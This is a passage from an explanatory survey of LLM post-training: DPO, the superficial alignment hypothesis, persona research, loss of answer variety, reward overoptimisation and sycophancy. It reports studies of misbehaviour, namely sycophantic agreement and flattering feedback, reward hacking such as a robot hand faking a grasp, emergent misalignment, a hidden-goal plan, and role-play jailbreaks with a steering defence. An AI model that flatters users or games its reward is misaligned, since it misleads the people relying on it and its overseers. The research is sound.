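|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh answers mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, but they did not have to come from the very latest model. In maths, updating the answering model only every 100 steps gave 58.9 on Math500, as good as online training. The chat results need some caution because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher, and answers grew longer during online training. The team used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval's scores also correct for length.

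Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem in these maths runs. The probability of the preferred answers did not fall much, and adding an SFT term to the loss did not help.

*CroCo* (2026) reports the opposite result for the multilingual model EuroLLM 9B. Offline DPO raised its average on Danish tasks by about 0.6 within 200 steps, while online DPO left the average within 0.2 of its starting value. The proposed explanation is that online training lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors, whereas offline DPO uses the reward model only once, to label the data. Both effects are small, so this is weaker evidence than the large gaps in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Still, it suggests that newly generated answers help only if they are ranked reliably.

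Fresh answers can also lack variety, since they all come from one model. Yang and colleagues therefore combine old and new data. A small network estimates how well each old pair still suits the policy, and the policy generates new answers mostly for prompts whose old pairs suit it poorly. They report better results than online DPO with 42% less labelling of new answers.

In direct comparisons, DPO has mostly needed less compute than PPO, with little difference in quality. Rafailov and colleagues, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and short dialogues. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, got a slightly lower average score from PPO than from DPO. Their PPO runs took about 28 hours on two servers and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. They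 had tuned PPO little and thought that more work might improve it, so the comparison is better evidence about compute than about which method is ultimately better. When DPO uses a fixed dataset, the reference model's probabilities never change, so the Tülu team saved memory by computing them once in advance and then unloading the reference model.

### What each stage adds

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use DPO between SFT and RLVR. Their developers published the data, code and model from each stage, so the scores can be tracked from one stage to the next. The table shows scores for Tülu 3 405B and Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. The two teams ran some tests under different settings, so only the changes between stages can be compared across the two models.

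| Benchmark | Tülu: SFT | Tülu: DPO | Tülu: RL | Olmo: SFT | Olmo: DPO | Olmo: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
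| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

In both recipes, DPO raised AlpacaEval scores the most, by 19 points for Tülu and 27 for Olmo, and lowered safety scores by two or three points. Tülu lost 3.5 points on MATH and needed reinforcement learning to recover them, while Olmo gained 12. This may be because Olmo's preference pairs contrast a strong model's responses with those of a very weak one, so they carry information about correct reasoning as well as style.

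The last stage, reinforcement learning, helped Olmo most on hard maths. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. But the last stage also lowered its AlpacaEval score by 10 points, even though the training included chat prompts scored by a language model. For Tülu, RLVR raised the overall average from 79.6 to 80.7 at 405 billion parameters, from 75.9 to 76.0 at 70 billion and from 64.4 to 64.8 at 8 billion.

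Training a model only on chat preferences or only on maths can also make it worse at the other. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained with online DPO on chat alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both gave 57.3%, close to the result for maths alone. It also gave better scores on both chat tests than training on chat alone.

The Olmo team tested whether RLVR would produce the same gains without DPO before it, which stage-by-stage scores can't show. They used the 7-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, with ten benchmarks and a single run of each version. The average score was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added instead, and 74.1 with DPO followed by RLVR, so each method contributed something the other did not. On benchmarks where reinforcement learning could not improve scores much, such as AlpacaEval, the model that had been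 through DPO kept its lead.

The order of these stages varies among open recipes. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a further alignment stage.

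## What tuning changes in the model and what it leaves alone

Because tuning took so little computation compared with pretraining, OpenAI concluded that it mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalized this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment, their word for tuning, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write like a forum troll, a textbook or a patient expert. If the hypothesis is right, tuning mainly makes the patient expert the default.

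### A thousand demonstrations

A model should need few examples to pick up a format. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers were all written in the style of a helpful assistant.

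Crowd workers then compared the answers of the tuned model, LIMA, with those of other assistants on 300 prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

LIMA, tuned on a thousand examples, also did better than a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000. But the percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, and workers strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time, so LIMA did not match the best tuning of early 2023.

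LIMA could hold a conversation even though its training data contained no conversations, and adding 30 example conversations made it much better at this. It learned less about refusing harmful requests. Only 13 training examples dealt with them, and LIMA gave unsafe answers to 4 of the 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

### Which tokens change

LIMA gives indirect evidence of what tuning does, based on how little data tuning needs. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's chosen token.

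The base model ranked the token the tuned model chose first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The other tokens mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size were also the base model's first choices. Differences shrank as an answer went on. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, with 5% to 7% of tokens outside the base model's top three.

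This method makes the base model look more like an assistant than it is, because the base model is always continuing text that the tuned model has written. A 200-token answer would still contain about 45 tokens that the base model did not rank first, and a single one can decide what follows. For example, an answer that begins with "Sorry" will probably be a refusal. Lin and colleagues show that an opening can also help the base model, which answered the question fluently when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

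They therefore tried to replace tuning with a prompt, as Askell and colleagues had done with their 14 conversations. Their prompt, called URIAL, contained general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. The examples copied ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table shows the average scores.

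| Base model | Bare template | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Style seems to account for much of the gain. When the researchers instead searched 800,000 examples for the ones most relevant to each question, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.72. But this may partly reflect what the judges liked, since an answer with a warm opening and a tidy list can score well whether or not tuning has made the model more capable. Lin and colleagues say that developers may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and agents.

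### The critics' case

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The LIMA-style model solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-style model 84.4% of the time and the maths model 0.24%. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o did favour the model trained for the task. Preference judgements can therefore favour a much less accurate model, though they do not always do so, and LIMA's main evidence consisted of such judgements.

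The researchers also varied the amount of training data and had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew, and accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples.

This does not show whether the extra examples taught the model to reason or taught it to use reasoning it already had. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the two. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. They froze everything in the base model except the output layer and trained that layer to imitate the tuned model's token probabilities. The modified model could choose different words, but its earlier layers still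 processed text in the same way. They called what the model gained from this training superficial knowledge.

| | Llama 2 7B: base | Output layer only | Chat version | Llama 2 13B: base | Output layer only | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
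| Harmful answers (AdvBench) | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Changing the output layer removed all the harmful answers on this test, but on average it recovered only 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. In one maths example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry, for $204, $160 and $330. The base model ignored the quantities and gave a total of $203. With the new output layer, it set out the calculation step by step, as the chat version did, but added the amounts up to $894 instead of $694. One wrong digit made the answer wrong, so changing a small share of tokens can still make a large difference.

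### A definition in bits

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure how much information someone must add to a model to get good performance. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

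C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a patch to the parameters, all of which count towards its length. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it.

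The limits Vergara-Browne and colleagues found were low. Their three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs hardly improved on this, so saturating the test may take far more information, which fits what Raghavendra and colleagues found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also argue that the output layer is an arbitrary place to look for superficial changes. Training it alone took more information and gave lower accuracy than other methods.

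They then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, but after post-training, anything beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. Post-training had put into the parameters what a user would otherwise have to supply. Some of this came from direct practice, since the post-training data included training examples for GSM8K. In another model, SmolLM3 3B, the best score they could reach also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training seems to have done more than make existing performance easier to reach.

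### After long reinforcement learning

Most of these studies tested chat tuning and school maths, while developers now also run long reinforcement learning on hard problems. It is still true that a model picks up an assistant's format from very little data. The claim that its factual knowledge comes from pretraining also mostly holds, since fine-tuning teaches new facts slowly and can damage old ones. But a small dataset is not enough to make a good assistant for tasks where answers can be wrong. Olmo 3.1 32B learned from far more demonstrations than LIMA, yet it did poorly at competition mathematics until it was trained with DPO and reinforcement learning.

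It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. A hundred attempts then have an 87% chance of including at least one correct solution. Training can reward the correct solutions until the model solves the problem nearly every time. The model arguably had the ability before training, but a user who asked for one answer would have had a 98% chance of getting a wrong one.

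Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, cite evidence for and against the view that post-training only draws out abilities the model already has. In one 2025 study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that this view may become less accurate as post-training grows.

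### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that tuning selects a character. To predict stories, speeches and forum threads, a base model has to learn how people of many kinds, fictional robots and real chatbots speak and act. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model. They don't claim to have originated the idea, which other writers had been discussing since at least 2022.

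The account predicts that if developers train a model to give answer y to prompt x, the Assistant will become more like the sort of person who would give that answer. This would explain emergent misalignment, a surprising result in which models trained only to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways too. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider change does not appear.

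Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that nobody would have trained for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a common example in writing about dangerous AI.

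Their third kind of evidence comes from inside the network. Researchers can identify patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and most of these patterns keep their meaning through post-training. In GPT-4o, the pattern that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Some patterns, such as those for refusals, are specific to tuned models, but in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

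Some behaviour fits the account less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 once reasoned correctly that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was portraying the Assistant badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour can be taken as support for it and strange behaviour can be explained as a faulty performance.

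They say they do not know how complete the account is. The possibilities range from a network that only simulates characters and has no aims of its own to one that has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters has that goal.

One of their experiments counts against the view that a tuned model is still a neutral simulator. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the model's task, with heads for a sum about dice and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across variants of the test, its base model typically gave each about half the probability. The tuned model's result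 favoured the Assistant's preferences even though the model was writing the user's words. The researchers suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes, though they consider other explanations.

Large-scale reinforcement learning could also make the account less accurate, because it gives a model more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that no character in the pretraining text displayed. Marks and colleagues had not noticed this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but that is their impression rather than a measured result.

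### Finding the Assistant inside the network

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the character directly in three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts per role. They averaged the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each token, to get one vector for each role. They also computed a vector for the model answering as itself.

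The direction along which the roles differed most was very similar in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default Assistant was close to the first end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's vector minus the average of the role vectors.

They then steered the models by adding a multiple of this vector to the activations. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the Assistant made the models much more resistant to jailbreaks that rely on role-play.

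The axis already stood for helpful people before tuning, and post-training presumably added the idea of being an AI. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models, which had not been trained as assistants. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant, their completions described more therapists and consultants, more people who called themselves friendly or kind, and fewer people with a religious purpose. This strongly supports the persona account, though it covers only two models and one direction. Together, all the role directions explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat.

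Post-training seems to hold models near the Assistant's end of the axis only loosely. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, they stayed there. They drifted away when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature, and models that had moved further from the Assistant were more likely to answer harmful questions. Lu and colleagues countered the drift by setting a minimum τ for the activations' component along the axis:

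h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector and v is the axis. If v has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the component of h along v is 3, the formula adds 2v. If the component is 7, the formula leaves h unchanged. With the best settings, this method cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

### Training a character on purpose

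Companies deliberately train their assistants' characters but do not publish the full methods. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues developed an open method and used it to give three small models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones.

For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, including one about finding humour in serious topics. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, used the constitution to answer prompts in character, and the model in training answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trained the model to prefer the in-character answers. Next, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, which the researchers used for supervised fine-tuning. One model, trained to be nonchalant, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key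 Language Assistant Meta AI".

To test how deeply training had changed the model, the researchers began conversations with an ordinary answer from the original model and had the trained model continue. A classifier then predicted the persona from the second answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both steps. When users told the models to stop playing the persona, the trained models also stayed in character better than models given only a prompt describing it. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little for the two benevolent personas tested, but most dropped for the malicious one, whose constitution included instructions to mislead people.

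So developers can change the Assistant's manner and apparent values a great deal with little effect on what the model can do. The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and other language models judged most of the results, as Maiya and colleagues acknowledge. DPO may also have taught the students more than the constitution contained, because GLM wrote all the preferred answers and the student wrote all the rejected ones. In the work of Blank and colleagues, the same arrangement passed on sycophancy from Qwen.

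### Less variety

Settling on one character and one style makes a model's answers less varied. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared the stages of training and found that RLHF models gave less varied answers than SFT models but performed better on prompts unlike their training data.

The loss is easiest to measure when a prompt asks for variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models told to choose among options with equal probability gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases that option's logit, the score from which the model computes a token's probability, was more than 14 above the next highest, giving it odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes choices more random, to 2 would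 halve a gap of 14 but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the problem to post-training for following instructions.

Creative writing is harder to assess. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, argued that different companies' models have converged on the same ideas. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

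Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues scored how similar two answers were and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also think of rivers first. The dominance of one metaphor among finished assistants also doesn't show how much tuning contributed to it.

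Preference training need not reduce variety. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), so answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. With a perfect reward model, two equally good metaphors would therefore keep the same relative odds after tuning. One proposed explanation for reduced variety is typicality bias. According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), labellers systematically prefer familiar text, so typical answers get higher rewards than equally good unusual ones.

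Even a slight bias could have a large effect. Suppose the reference model gives three equally good metaphors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and labellers' taste for the familiar adds α ln π_ref(y | x) to each reward. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

With α = 0.1, the rewards of the first and last metaphors differ by only 0.09, so labellers would choose the first about 52% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, however, the exponent is 6, and the best policy gives the first metaphor 95% of the time and the last 0.4%. The bias could therefore be enough to reduce variety, but this calculation doesn't show that it is the main cause. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT also affects variety, and that its effects differ from those of reward-based training depending on whether one measures variety in single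 tokens or whole answers.

Users can recover some of the variety through prompting. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draws one according to those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably made answers more varied by their measure. So at least some of the less common ideas are still in the model. Developers can also address the problem in training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting preference data, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many valid answers.

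## How optimising for approval goes wrong

If labellers slightly prefer familiar text, tuning can make the model choose the same metaphor almost every time. Tuning can likewise exaggerate any feature that raises the reward model's score without improving the answers. As training goes on, the score keeps rising, while the answers improve at first, then level off and may get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

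### A reward model in place of people

Tracking overoptimisation with human judges would be very expensive, because researchers would need thousands of new judgements at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model as a stand-in for people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored its answers with the gold model.

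The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model it started from. One formula fitted each method, where the gain is the rise in gold score since the start:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a reflects how quickly answers improve, and b reflects how quickly the damage builds up. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when tested up to n = 60,000.

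Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so ln d = a/b − 1 and the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·d

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, with a gain of 1. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of roughly 148 answers. The gain disappears at d = 4, a divergence of 16, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers per prompt, so few developers will do it by accident.

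Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8, when d = 4.5 and the divergence is about 20. If training continues to a divergence of about 148, the answers are no better than at the start.

PPO also moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against divergence, the two methods' curves looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak.

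### Why the gold score falls

Part of the problem is noise, which makes gains look larger than they are. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then, on average, be only 1 point above average on the gold score, because picking high proxy scores also tends to pick errors that happen to be positive. But if both the gold scores and the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting more strongly for the proxy score never lowers the average gold score.

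Gao and colleagues think most of the fall comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy will reward length, and the policy will keep making answers longer after the extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. A policy could in principle also manipulate its reward model deliberately. They considered their models too weak for that, but warned that the formulas might fail for stronger ones.

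Larger proxies were harder to exploit. b shrank smoothly as proxy size grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The KL penalty helped less than one might expect. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A heavier penalty just made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The result is compatible with the poor ratings InstructGPT got without a penalty, because a penalty that works like early stopping still helps when training would otherwise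 run too long.

Removing the reward model does not solve the problem either. Rafailov and others later found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods.

### What more comparisons buy

An obvious remedy is to train the reward model on more data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and above that more data helped. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better score. The team found no simple law for the effect of dataset size.

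Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(ln M, K) )

In a simple model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected reward of that best answer is at most σ√(2 ln(2M)) above the mean, a limit that grows very slowly with M. A policy that moves by a divergence of K from its starting point can also gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, and Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and policy comes within a constant factor of it.

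According to this law, doubling a dataset from 30,000 to 60,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 3%. Doubling the gain requires multiplying ln M by four, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The law also suggests that each doubling of the data justifies training the policy to diverge by at most an extra ln 2, or about 0.69. A policy that diverges less than the data allow wastes some of the data, and one that diverges further starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

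Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that returns diminish steeply than that the exact formula is right. They also used no human labels and trained no policy, since the researchers only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

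The theory assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance, so it does not cover collecting comparisons on the policy's new answers and retraining the reward model as training goes on. Gao and colleagues worked out what their own formula implies for this. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model as good as the first, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·ln(d/k)) = d(a − b·ln d) + b·d·ln k

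With the made-up constants for reinforcement learning above, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0, because the policy would train against each reward model too briefly to exploit it much. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. Adding rounds also does nothing about ordinary noise.

### Labellers' own mistakes

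These experiments leave out human mistakes, because the gold model that replaces the human raters is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from the early work on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it, because that was enough to satisfy the person watching. A reward model that predicted the person's judgments more accurately would not have helped, since it would have reproduced the same mistake.

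For chat assistants, the best-studied result of such mistakes is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Researchers had documented it before it came to wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). All five gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

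To find out whether human judgements encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression predicted the labeller's choice from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The features therefore captured most of what that reward model had learned.

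All else equal, labellers were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. The effects were small, with no single feature changing the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

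A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each, the researchers had a model write thousands of answers that agreed with the user and kept the most convincing one. The reward model for Claude 2 scored this sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so many of their errors probably came from failing to spot a persuasive falsehood rather than from wanting to be flattered.

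### How much labellers reward agreement

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues studied; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website; and Community Alignment, which comes from annotators in five countries. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

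| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap overall | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Labellers favoured agreement, but only weakly, and often when the user had a valid point. This is evidence against the claim that people generally reward flattery. The high figure for Chatbot Arena shows that people do reward it in some datasets, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that pushed back on invalid moral claims. The three projects recruited different people and gave them different tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

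Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many examples of users being praised for correct claims may learn to favour agreement in general, even with users who are wrong. They did not train any models on the three datasets, so they could not check how often this happens.

### How training amplifies a trait

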